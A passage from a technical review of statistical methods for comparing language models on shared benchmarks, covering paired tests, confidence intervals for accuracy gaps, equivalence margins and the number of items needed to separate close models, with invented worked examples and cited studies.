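The same argument arises over the sign test, which is older than McNemar's test and counts how many differences are positive and how many are negative. StatsDirect notes that the exact McNemar test is a special case of the sign test. Textbooks usually drop ties, meaning pairs with no difference. Critics object that ties are evidence for "no difference", so dropping 474 of them exaggerates the evidence for a difference.

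One proposed remedy is to give half the ties to each model. This turns the 18–8 split on 500 items into 255–245, with a p-value of 0.69. But 10–0, 30–20 and 60–50 also become 255–245, so the benefit of testing both models on the same items is lost. The binomial test also overestimates the noise. It treats all 500 items as coin tosses, which gives the lead a standard deviation of about 22 items, but only the 26 disagreements can go either way, and their lead has a standard deviation of about 5. Under this rule, even a 26–0 result would have a p-value of 0.26.

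Another remedy is to settle each tie with a coin toss. This makes the false-alarm rate correct, but the tosses add noise of the same size, and two researchers with identical data can reach different conclusions. Dropping the ties is better than either remedy.

The critics have a stronger case when people make the judgements. Suppose that 500 readers each compare an answer from A with an answer from B, and 474 of them find the two equally good. If the rest split 18–8, that is evidence of which model readers prefer when they have a preference, but the 474 ties suggest that the choice of model doesn't matter to most readers. The remedy is to report the share of ties, which is one minus the disagreement rate, next to the test result.

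### Running only the items that might differ

If agreements add no evidence about which model is better, a researcher could save money by skipping the items on which the models will agree. Kübler and colleagues recommend this for testing compressed models, and they tried it on MMLU-Pro. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on all 12,032 questions, with enough randomness in its answers to change the score on about 20% of the questions each time. They then removed the 5,604 questions that it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and compared the original with two compressed versions on the rest.

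| Compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B | Disagreements on all 12,032 items | Disagreements on the 6,807 items kept | Share of disagreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) | 86% |
| Compressed cache | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) | 89% |

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Removing 5,604 items from 12,032 leaves 6,428, but the paper's percentages use 6,807, which would mean that only 5,225 items were dropped. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

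Skipping the items that had looked stable in ten runs reduces the number of answers needed, but it would have missed 11% to 14% of the disagreements. If the missed disagreements were split between the models in the same proportion as the others, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 6% to 8%. Removing the same number of items at random would have lowered it by about 25%. The ten full runs require about 120,000 answers and each later test saves about 5,200, so the method reduces the total only after about 23 tests. It suits an engineering team that checks many compressed copies of one model, but is less suited to comparing two unrelated models, because the items on which one is stable may be unstable for the other.

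Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, also found that models nearly always fail or nearly always solve many MMLU-Pro items. This was true of over half of the 2,000 items in the study, which were run ten times each on older and newer versions of two model families. Results on the rest changed in both directions. Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 on 34% of the items that could be analysed and worse on 28%, and Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 on 47% and worse on 39%. The overall gains were only 1.6 and 2.8 points respectively. A new version can solve an item that an old version nearly always failed, so a list of uninformative items goes out of date as models improve.

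*DualEval* (2026), a method for estimating the abilities of models and the properties of items together, leads to the same caution. It ranks items by Fisher information, which measures how much an item's result reveals about a model's ability. In three domains, ranking the models on only the top 10% of items gave a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, and the top 30% gave at least 0.99. Which items are informative depends on the models being compared, so *DualEval* recommends choosing the items again as abilities shift.

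However, a high rank correlation is only weak evidence that close models are in the right order. In a ranking of 20 models, first could swap with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, and the correlation would still be 0.985. A short benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still put many close models in the wrong order.

Some methods can also remove items on which the models disagree. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) drops items whose text closely resembles that of other items, and also items that rank the models in nearly the same way as others do. The second rule makes sense for producing a ranking from fewer items. But two independent items that separate A from B in the same direction are two pieces of evidence, so dropping one weakens the test. The invariance result applies only to items on which the models agree, so it does not justify dropping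 either one.

### Paying for labels only where the answers differ

Sometimes the models' answers are cheap to collect but expensive to mark, for example when a doctor or a lawyer has to decide which answer is correct. If two models give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so only the questions they answer differently need marking to compare the models.

In the invented 30–20 example, if the models share wrong answers as often as models do on HELM, they give different answers on 86 of the 500 items, and an expert has to mark only those 86. The labels give b and c exactly and, with the total of 500, the exact accuracy gap of 2 points. Only each model's own accuracy remains unknown, because the answers on the unmarked items could all be right or all be wrong. The method works best for short answers that a program can compare. Two essays are almost never identical,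 so someone would have to judge whether they say the same thing.

Maximum-discrepancy evaluation goes further and uses only the items on which models differ most. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed this in 2008 for comparing models of perception. In 2020 Haotao Wang and colleagues applied it to image classifiers. They searched a large collection of unlabelled images for those on which two classifiers gave the most distant labels, and asked people to label only these. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applies the idea to language models. It generates a large pool of instructions, picks for each pair of models the K instructions whose responses differ most, and asks people which response is better. Ten models make 45 pairs, so with K = 10 people would judge 450 pairs of responses, however large the pool. *Evaluating Reward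 Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses the approach on reward models, which score other models' answers during training.

The method finds the weaknesses of good models with few judgments, and a judge who rates both responses badly has found a failure that the two models share. But the results can't be converted into an accuracy gap. If A wins seven of the ten most extreme cases, its win share on the milder disagreements could be quite different, and nobody has counted how many of those there are. The outcome also depends on how the researcher measures the difference between two responses, which can be worded very differently and still be equally useful.

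A reduced set of this kind is also specific to the two models used to build it. A third model will disagree with A and B on other items, including some that the researcher removed. A new version of A that does worse on easy questions may show no decline on the reduced set, because easy questions were the most likely to be removed.

### Items chosen because one model failed them

Deleting the items on which the models agree is safe because that rule treats both models alike. A rule that looks at only one model's results can reverse the verdict. In the invented 30–20 example, the p-value on all 500 items is 0.20, and model B fails 120 of them. Suppose a benchmark builder who wants hard questions keeps only those 120. B now scores 0% and A scores 25%, and the disagreements split 30–0, with a p-value of about two in a billion. If the builder had instead kept only the 110 items that A fails, B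 would have won 20–0, with a p-value of about two in a million.

In both cases, the choice of items determined the winner before anyone ran the test. A model can't win a disagreement on an item that was included because that model failed it. If two equally accurate models split their disagreements 25–25, keeping only the items that one of them failed would give the other a 25–0 win.

Running the models again after the selection removes part of the bias, because some failures are bad luck. A model that solves an item half the time will often solve it on the next attempt. But the selection also picks out items that the model fails consistently, and it will fail those again on every run.

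Benchmark builders do select items this way. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025, excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. This is a sensible way to make a hard benchmark, but it puts the screening models at a disadvantage against every other model. Part of a newer model's lead over them therefore comes from the selection. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more wrong answers, so the disadvantage can also extend to other models from the same companies as the screening models.

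The pruning by Kübler and colleagues is milder, since they removed the items the original model always solved as well as those it always failed, but they still used only the original's results. When the two models disagree, the compressed copy loses on items the original always solves and wins on items it always fails. Removing both kinds is neutral if the lost disagreements happen to balance, but the totals in the table above don't show whether they do. This is easy to check by running one compressed version on the full benchmark and comparing its win share on the kept and the removed items.

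## How large is the gap, and how uncertain is the estimate?

In the invented example the estimated gap is 2 points for every split, but the uncertainty around those 2 points depends on the split. With each item scored +1, −1 or 0 as in the previous section, the average score is the gap, and its standard error, the paired standard error, is

SE = √( [(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N ).

With an 18–8 split on 500 items, the bracket is 0.052 − 0.0004 = 0.0516. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0102, or 1.02 percentage points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the gap is 2 points, so the interval runs from just above 0 to 4.0 points.

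| Invented example: only A – only B | Paired standard error | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.63 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | −3.2 to 7.2 |
| 18–8 | 1.02 points | 0.0 to 4.0 | −3.2 to 7.2 |
| 30–20 | 1.41 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | −3.2 to 7.2 |
| 60–50 | 2.10 points | −2.1 to 6.1 | −3.2 to 7.2 |

The interval's width grows roughly with the square root of the number of disagreements. The 60–50 split has eleven times as many disagreements as the 10–0 split, and its interval is 3.3 times as wide. A buyer also learns more from the interval than from a p-value. The 30–20 result (p = 0.20) is compatible with anything from B being almost a point better to A being almost five points better, and the buyer might choose differently in those two cases.

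### Why pairing narrows the interval

If the two scores were independent, A's standard error of 1.85 points and B's of 1.91 would combine to √(1.85² + 1.91²) = 2.66. That gives an unpaired interval of 2 ± 5.2 points whatever the split. Miller gives the formula that connects the two intervals:

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' item scores. The higher the correlation, the more of the luck in the draw of items cancels. For two models with similar accuracy, the paired interval is about √(1 − ρ) times as wide as the unpaired one.

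In 2024, Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for the frontier models of that time, which made paired intervals 16% to 45% narrower than unpaired ones. Miller's worked example understates the gain from pairing. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives a one-third reduction in variance, but the paper's formula gives one half.

A reader who has only two published scores can still use these figures. If the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.7, a lead of 78% to 76% on 500 items has a margin of error between 2.9 and 4.4 points, so the interval around the 2-point lead includes zero throughout that range.

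The unpaired interval is wider than necessary when the correlation is positive. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* tested both methods on simulated medical studies with matched patients. In one setting with no true difference, the unpaired 95% intervals contained the true value 97.4% of the time and the paired ones 94.7%, and the unpaired ones were 13.5% wider. The extra width can be larger on benchmarks, where a correlation of 0.7 makes the unpaired interval 83% wider than the paired one.

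Miller uses two fictional models to show how confidence intervals can change a comparison. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. But the paired intervals for Dreadnought's wins both include zero, while the interval for Galleon's win runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise.

### Why comparing two error bars gives wrong answers

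Many charts show a separate error bar for each model, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the invented example, A's 95% interval runs from 74.4% to 81.6% and B's from 72.3% to 79.7%. The intervals overlap for most of their length, and they would be the same for the 10–0 split, where the evidence for A is strong.

The overlap rule is too strict even for unrelated samples. Two 95% bars stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), but the gap only has to exceed 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²) to be significant at the 5% level, which is about 30% less when the two standard errors are equal. The rule is even stricter for paired results. On the 500 invented items, the bars would separate only at a gap of about 7.4 points, whereas McNemar's statistic reaches significance at 2.8 points when there are 50 disagreements.

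Bars that show one standard error on either side are about half as long, and can lead readers to the opposite mistake. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that AI labs mostly draw these shorter bars, often without a label. It reports only one exception, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but people read it as nearly certain to do so. The conference submission checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) allows one-standard-error bars if the paper states what they are. It recommends reporting a two-standard-error bar rather than claiming a 96% interval if nobody has verified that the errors are normally distributed.

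Arawjo recommends 95% intervals instead, and notes that two that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. That figure holds for independent samples. When both models took the same items, what touching bars mean depends on the correlation, which the chart does not show:

| Correlation between the models' item scores | p-value when one-standard-error bars just touch | p-value when 95% bars just touch |
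|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00009 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0000004 |

The shorter bars can come closer to the usual 5% threshold on a shared benchmark, but only by coincidence. Arawjo's advice is sound for showing the uncertainty in one model's score. To compare two models, a developer should report the interval for the gap itself, as Miller recommends.

### Where the simple formula fails

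The paired standard error is estimated from the observed disagreements, so it is unreliable when there are few. This happens with small benchmarks, with two versions of one model, and when both models score near 100%. For example, two models that each fail five items can disagree on at most ten.

Suppose that A and B differ on three of 500 items and A wins all three. The simple interval for A's lead runs from −0.1 to 1.3 points. But if A's true lead were 1.5 points and B never won an item, A would win three or fewer about 6% of the time, so the data do not rule out a lead that large. If the models never disagreed, the formula would give a gap of exactly zero with no uncertainty, which a sample of 500 items cannot justify. Statisticians have proposed several corrections.

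**The Agresti–Min adjustment** adds 0.5 to each of the four cells of the two-by-two table and then applies the simple formula. MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, lists it among the alternatives in its statistics help pages.

**Newcombe's interval** starts from a Wilson interval for each model's score. A Wilson interval contains every true accuracy under which the observed score would be unsurprising, so it never extends below 0% or above 100%. Newcombe's method combines the two intervals into one for the difference in accuracy, and narrows it using an estimate of the correlation between the models' results.

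**Tango's interval**, from *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (Tango, 1998), applies Wilson's idea to the gap. For each possible true gap, Tango finds the most likely disagreement rate if that gap were true and uses it to compute a standard error. The interval contains every possible gap that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed gap. For a gap of zero, the calculation reduces to McNemar's statistic, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that version of the test rejects at the 5% level.

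| Method | 3–0 split on 500 items | 0–0 split on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | −0.1 to 1.3 | 0 to 0 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.0 to 1.4 | 0 to 0 |
| Agresti–Min | −0.2 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Newcombe (A at 78%) | −0.3 to 1.5 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Tango | −0.2 to 1.7 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

The bootstrap does not help, for the same reason as in the earlier 4–0 example. The choice of interval matters less when there are more disagreements. For the 10–0 split, Tango's interval is 1.1 to 3.6 points and the simple interval is 0.8 to 3.2. For the other three invented splits, the two differ by about 0.2 points at most. PSIAIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of that statistics package, works through a 15–6 split on 46 pairs. The simple interval there is 0.9 to 38.3 points, Newcombe's is 0.3 to 37.0 and Tango's is 0.04 to 37.7.

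Tango checked the methods by simulation, with 1,000 trials per setting. The table below restates the settings in terms of models. A's true accuracy is 80% and B's is 70%, and the settings differ in how often B solves an item that A fails. The last column is for the method that multiplies an exact interval for A's win share by the observed disagreement rate to get an interval for the gap.

| Items that only B solves | Items in the sample | Simple formula | Tango | Exact win-share interval, rescaled |
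|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 30 | 92.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| 14% | 80 | 94.4% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| 4% | 30 | 91.7% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| 4% | 80 | 94.1% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| 0% | 30 | 80.0% | 98.4% | 36.5% |
| 0% | 80 | 91.5% | 94.3% | 39.0% |

The percentages show how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true gap. The rescaled interval performs badly because it treats the observed disagreement rate as exact. If B never wins, the interval cannot extend above that rate, so it misses the true gap whenever the sample contains an average number of disagreements or fewer. Treating the number of disagreements as fixed is valid for testing which model is better, but not for estimating the size of the gap.

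Researchers often publish a bootstrap interval next to an exact test, and *evalci* returns an interval with every paired test. The interval and the p-value can imply different amounts of uncertainty. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) reports a gain of 2.3 points over its strongest baseline, with a paired bootstrap interval of 0.7 to 3.9 and an exact p-value of 0.0265. An interval that narrow would normally go with a p-value of about 0.005. The mismatch is larger because the bootstrap kept each question category's share of the benchmark fixed, which can remove some of the noise, and because the exact test is conservative. The gain is significant by either method, but the lead looks less secure from the p-value than from the interval.

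### How badly intervals do on small benchmarks

Miller recommends the simple formula for benchmarks with many questions, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The disagreement is about smaller benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that difficult benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the plus-or-minus-1.96 rule in large samples.) They cite one benchmark of 15 competition mathematics problems and another of 75 machine-learning contests. They also argue that researchers should analyse the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately, which turns one large sample into many small ones.

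Their simulations used 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With one model and 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval performed well. For two models on the same questions, they drew each model's true accuracy at random between 0% and 100%, drew a correlation that was usually positive, and generated paired results. On small samples, every non-Bayesian interval they tried, including the paired version of the simple formula and the bootstrap, had coverage far below its nominal level.

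Their preferred method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, the distribution of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution after seeing them. The program draws 10,000 combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and their correlation from the prior, and weights each by the probability that it would produce the observed two-by-two table. The interval is the middle 95% of the accuracy gaps in the weighted draws. These intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

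Two features of the design make the result look more general than it is. First, the main simulations generated the data from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the others. Second, two accuracies drawn evenly between 0% and 100% differ by 33 points on average, so the simulated pairs were typically much further apart than neighbours on a leaderboard. In extra runs with two equally accurate models, the paired simple interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the true gap widened. Bowyer and colleagues also did not test Tango's interval, which performed well in Tango's own simulations with 30 items. For close models on a few hundred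 items, the simple formula is usually adequate if there are more than a handful of disagreements, and Tango's interval is a safer default with no drawback.

### The probability that A is better

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that A is better, which most readers wrongly think a p-value gives. If every true win share for A between 0% and 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for that share is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + b and 1 + c. The probability that A is better is the posterior probability that the share exceeds one half.

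| Invented example: only A – only B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 99.95% |
| 18–8 | 97% |
| 30–20 | 92% |
| 60–50 | 83% |

With this prior, the probability that the trailing model is really better is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value. For an 18–8 split, that is half of 0.052, or 2.6%. The Bayesian analysis and the mid-p test therefore use the same arithmetic but differ in their assumptions and in how they describe the result.

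Under the flat prior, a true win share of 95% is as plausible as one of 52%, which is unrealistic for two strong models from different companies. If the prior instead carries as much weight as 98 earlier disagreements that split 49–49, the probability that A is better after an 18–8 split falls from 97% to 81%. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that only the benchmark results determine the interval, and they acknowledge that more specific priors can be arbitrary. Researchers who report such a probability should state the prior they used.

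### Better, not worse, equivalent or undecided

A test of whether two models differ gives either a significant or a nonsignificant result, and a nonsignificant result does not show that the models are equal, though people often read it that way. Tango describes a trial in which 44 patients used two disinfection systems for contact lenses. One system worked for all 44 and the other for 43. The original investigator got a one-sided p-value of 0.5 and concluded that the systems were equivalent. Tango rejects this conclusion because a single disagreement could never have given a significant result, whether or not the systems were equivalent.

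To show that two things are close, a researcher has to say how close and then rule out anything larger. The largest difference that would not matter in practice is the margin. Four verdicts can then be read off the interval for the gap:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| A is better | The 95% interval lies entirely above zero |
| A is not worse by more than the margin (non-inferiority) | The lower end of the 90% interval is above minus the margin |
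| The models are equivalent within the margin | The whole 90% interval lies between minus and plus the margin |
| Undecided | None of these holds, and B is not better either |

The interval is 90% because these are one-sided tests at the 5% level, and each end of a 90% interval leaves out 5%. Showing equivalence takes two such tests, one against each end of the margin, a procedure known as two one-sided tests (TOST). Some older papers, including Tango's, use "equivalence" for what is now usually called non-inferiority. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* uses the modern term and presents Tango's interval as the one that naturally goes with the standard non-inferiority test for paired yes-or-no data. In the contact lens trial, Tango's 90% interval ended at −9.6 points, so the trial narrowly showed that one system was not worse than the other by more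 than 10 points.

Applied to invented results with a margin of one point, the rules give:

| Invented result | Gap | 90% interval | A better? | A not worse by more than 1 point? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 on 500 items | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 18–8 on 500 items | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | Borderline | Yes | No |
| 30–20 on 500 items | 2.0 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes | No |
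| 60–50 on 500 items | 2.0 | −1.4 to 5.4 | No | No | No |
| 25–25 on 500 items | 0.0 | −2.3 to 2.3 | No | No | No |
| 18–8 on 5,000 items | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | Borderline | Yes | Yes |

The identical scores and p-value of 1 in the 25–25 row do not establish that the models are within one point of each other, because a true gap of two points in either direction could easily produce a tie. Even two models with the same result on every item need at least 268 items to pass Tango's test with a one-point margin.

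A buyer who prefers B because it is cheaper needs the upper end of the interval instead. If the buyer accepts a gap of up to 4 points, B passes on the 10–0 and 18–8 splits but not on 30–20 or 60–50. The first two splits give the strongest evidence both that A is better and that B is not far behind.

A gap can be both real and negligible. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, and the researchers chose 0.25 points as the margin for equivalence. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval excludes zero but lies inside the margin, so they called the two models equivalent.

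The same reasoning settles part of the dispute over compressed models. Kübler and colleagues objected to the rule of thumb of ignoring accuracy losses of up to two points, because their test could detect much smaller ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also uses two points, but as an equivalence margin that must contain the whole interval. By the simple formula, the 90% interval for the loss that Kübler and colleagues measured is 0.05 to 0.52 points for the compressed Llama 3.3 70B and 0.48 to 1.10 points for the compressed Llama 3.1 8B. Both losses are real but smaller than two points. Whether a loss of one point is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

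*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests all 28 pairs among eight top-scoring models for equivalence within a margin of 5 points, and repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7. It compares 62 values per model using Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' values as independent. If the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, a paired test would give narrower intervals and could confirm equivalence for more pairs.

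Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. The 60–50 split, for example, passes the equivalence test with a margin of 5.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade text, computes the smallest margin at which each of its null results would pass, and treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. For one replication with 33 observations, the limit was 0.427 standard deviations, which is too wide to be useful, and the paper classes that result as inconclusive.

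## How many items does it take to separate two close models?

Adding items is often enough to settle an undecided comparison, and a researcher can calculate how many are needed before running either model. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size. If the true gap is 2 points, this takes from about 400 to more than 4,000 items, depending on how often the two models disagree.

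### The required number of items

As before, δ is the true gap and r the true disagreement rate, so the observed gap on N items has a standard error of √((r − δ²)/N). The test finds the gap when the observed value exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. A normally distributed quantity lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

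δ = 2.80 × √((r − δ²)/N).

Solving for N gives the required number of items,

N* = 7.85 × (r − δ²)/δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. Kotawala credits this formula to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. The table applies it to the invented example, on the assumption that the observed rates are the true ones.

| Invented example: only A – only B | Disagreement rate | A's win share | Items needed for a 2-point gap | Disagreements expected among them |
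|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 2.0% | 100% | 385 | 8 |
| 18–8 | 5.2% | 69% | 1,010 | 53 |
| 30–20 | 10.0% | 60% | 1,950 | 195 |
| 60–50 | 22.0% | 55% | 4,310 | 948 |

The 500 items of the example are enough only in the first row. The formula is also least accurate in that row, because it relies on a normal approximation and the expected number of disagreements is only eight. With 385 items, the exact test would have 78% power and the mid-p version 88%.

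The same 2-point gap needs eleven times as many items in the last row as in the first because the models disagree more often in the last row. On 500 items, A's expected lead is 10 items in every row. Chance moves that lead by roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, which is about 3 items with 10 disagreements and more than 10 items with 110. The extra disagreements favour each model equally often, so they leave the expected lead unchanged but add random variation around it.

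The required number of items grows almost in proportion to the disagreement rate and with the inverse square of the gap. At a 10% disagreement rate, a 1-point gap needs about 7,840 items and a half-point gap about 31,400. A company can therefore detect a small improvement between two versions of its own model on a benchmark that is far too small to detect the same gap between that model and a rival's, when the two versions disagree on far fewer items.

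### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Most people use a benchmark that already exists, so N is fixed and the useful question is how small a gap it can reveal. Turning the formula around gives

smallest detectable gap = √(7.85 × r/(N + 7.85)),

which is close to 2.80 × √(r/N) on all but tiny benchmarks.

| Items in the benchmark | r = 2% | r = 5.2% | r = 10% | r = 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
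| 100 | none | none | 8.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 12,032 (the size of MMLU-Pro) | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

"None" appears when no possible gap would give 80% power, because a gap can't be larger than the disagreement rate. For example, if two models disagree on 5.2% of items, a benchmark of 100 items can't reach 80% power even when one model wins every disagreement.

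Kotawala calls a gap below this limit unresolved. An unresolved gap can still be significant, because significance requires an observed lead of 1.96 standard errors, while 80% power requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. For example, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 295 to 249 on the HellaSwag items where they disagreed. This lead is just significant by McNemar's test on the benchmark's 10,042 items, but detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take 20,255 items.

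*SudoBench* shows what happens with very small samples. Each of its tests compares one AI agent with itself, with and without information about who authorised a request, on 45 paired scenarios. Its appendix lists what the exact test can reveal for each possible number of disagreements:

| Disagreements among the 45 pairs | Smallest significant lead | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
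| 5 or fewer | none | none |
| 6 | 6 pairs | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 8 pairs | 18.5 points |
| 20 | 10 pairs | 26.6 points |
| 45 | 15 pairs | 42.4 points |

The 45 pairs were still enough to answer most of the study's questions because the effects were very large. Giving the agent a list of the user's permissions raised the scores of nine out of ten models by 40 to 67 points in one family of scenarios. Of the 270 tests, 136 were significant, and in 127 of those the observed effect was at least as large as the smallest detectable one. But 45 pairs would be almost useless for ranking two models a few points apart.

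### Estimating the noise from a single score

The formulas need a disagreement rate, which a reader with two published scores does not have. Wang offers a rule of thumb: the paired standard error of the gap is close to the standard error of one model's own score. In symbols,

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the accuracy of either model.

On a 500-item benchmark where both models score around 79%, the rule gives a standard error for the gap of √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 1.8 points. A lead must then reach about 3.6 points, or 18 items, to be significant. The true gap has to be about 5.1 points for the test to have 80% power. Detecting a true gap of 2 points with the same power would take about 3,260 items.

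The rule implies that the models disagree on a share p(1 − p) of the items, which is 17% at 79% accuracy. That share corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the middle of the range that Anthropic reported for frontier models in 2024.

Wang's explanation starts from the fact that a model may solve a question on one run and fail it on another. Suppose that each question has its own probability u of being solved, and that two similar models share it. The probability that exactly one of them solves the question is then 2u(1 − u). If every question had the same u, equal to the models' accuracy p, the disagreement rate would be 2p(1 − p). But there are many real questions that a model nearly always solves and many that it nearly always fails, and the two models rarely differ on those. Wang describes this with a U-shaped distribution of u, Beta(p, 1 − p), under which the average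 disagreement rate is exactly p(1 − p), half the rate when every question has the same u.

The rule fits the public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, for pairs of models with similar scores. Wang found the same pattern on many other benchmarks, in a collection of more than 100,000 model pairs. The rule fits less well when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test, because the noise is then closer to that of two independent guessers. Two entries on SWE-bench Verified also depart from the trend, because one system applied a fixed filter to existing answers instead of generating new ones.

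Kotawala's published counts allow an independent check:

| Pair and benchmark | Rule of thumb | Actual paired standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, Winogrande (1,267 items) | 1.18 points | 1.23 points |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, MMLU-Pro | 0.44 points | 0.46 points |
| Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag | 0.38 points | 0.23 points |
| calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, MMLU-Pro | 0.41 points | 0.16 points |

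The rule works well for the first two pairs but overstates the noise for the others, so it can hide a real lead. The overstatement is unsurprising for the last pair, which are close relatives, but more surprising for Gemma and Llama, which come from different companies. The rule is useful for judging whether a published gap deserves attention, but the actual disagreements are a better guide for anyone who has the item-level results.

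The rule also assumes one answer per question. Averaging several answers can shrink the noise a good deal, as the next section explains.

### What the unpaired formula costs

When two models are tested on separate sets of items, the sample-size formula replaces r − δ² with the sum of the models' variances, p(1 − p) for each. For models scoring 78% and 76%, this gives about 6,950 items per model, however often they disagree. The paired formula gives 1,950 at a 10% disagreement rate.

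Kotawala measured the difference on real results by comparing every pair of five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. The paired formula needed fewer items every time. The median saving was a factor of 2.15, and the middle half of the savings were between 1.60 and 2.75. Theory predicts a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, and the measured savings were close to this prediction.

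Kotawala then tested whether N* items give the intended power. For each of three real pairs with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, Kotawala drew N* items at random, with replacement, from the full benchmark, ran McNemar's test, and repeated this 1,000 times. The test was significant in 79.6% to 82.7% of the runs. With 20% fewer items the figure fell to about 70%, and with 20% more it rose to about 88%. This is good evidence that the calculation of N* works for gaps of that size, but none of the three pairs was close by leaderboard standards.

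A common shortcut can give only about half the number of items needed. It takes the number of items per model from a calculator for unpaired comparisons and multiplies it by 1 − ρ to allow for the pairing. Kotawala tried this with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, where the correct number is 1,028. According to the paper, three widely used tools (the formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power, and the R package pwr) return 736, which becomes 515 when multiplied by 0.7. The Python library statsmodels returns 1,471, which becomes 1,030.

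The factor of two is missing because 736 accounts for the noise of only one model. The variance of the difference between two models includes the noise of both, and is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) when their accuracies are similar. The list of affected tools may be wrong, since the documented formula for pwr's two-proportion function already includes the factor of two and should return 1,471. Researchers can check their own calculator by entering 65% and 60%. If it returns about 736, the correct number of items is its result times 2(1 − ρ). If it returns about 1,471, the correct number is its result times 1 − ρ. Kotawala does not claim that any published AI evaluation contains this mistake.

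### The warning from 2020

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave the first systematic warning about low statistical power in language research, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They examined GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests on which researchers then competed for the top score. For each test, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that the test could detect 80% of the time, and compared this with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

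| GLUE test | Items | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
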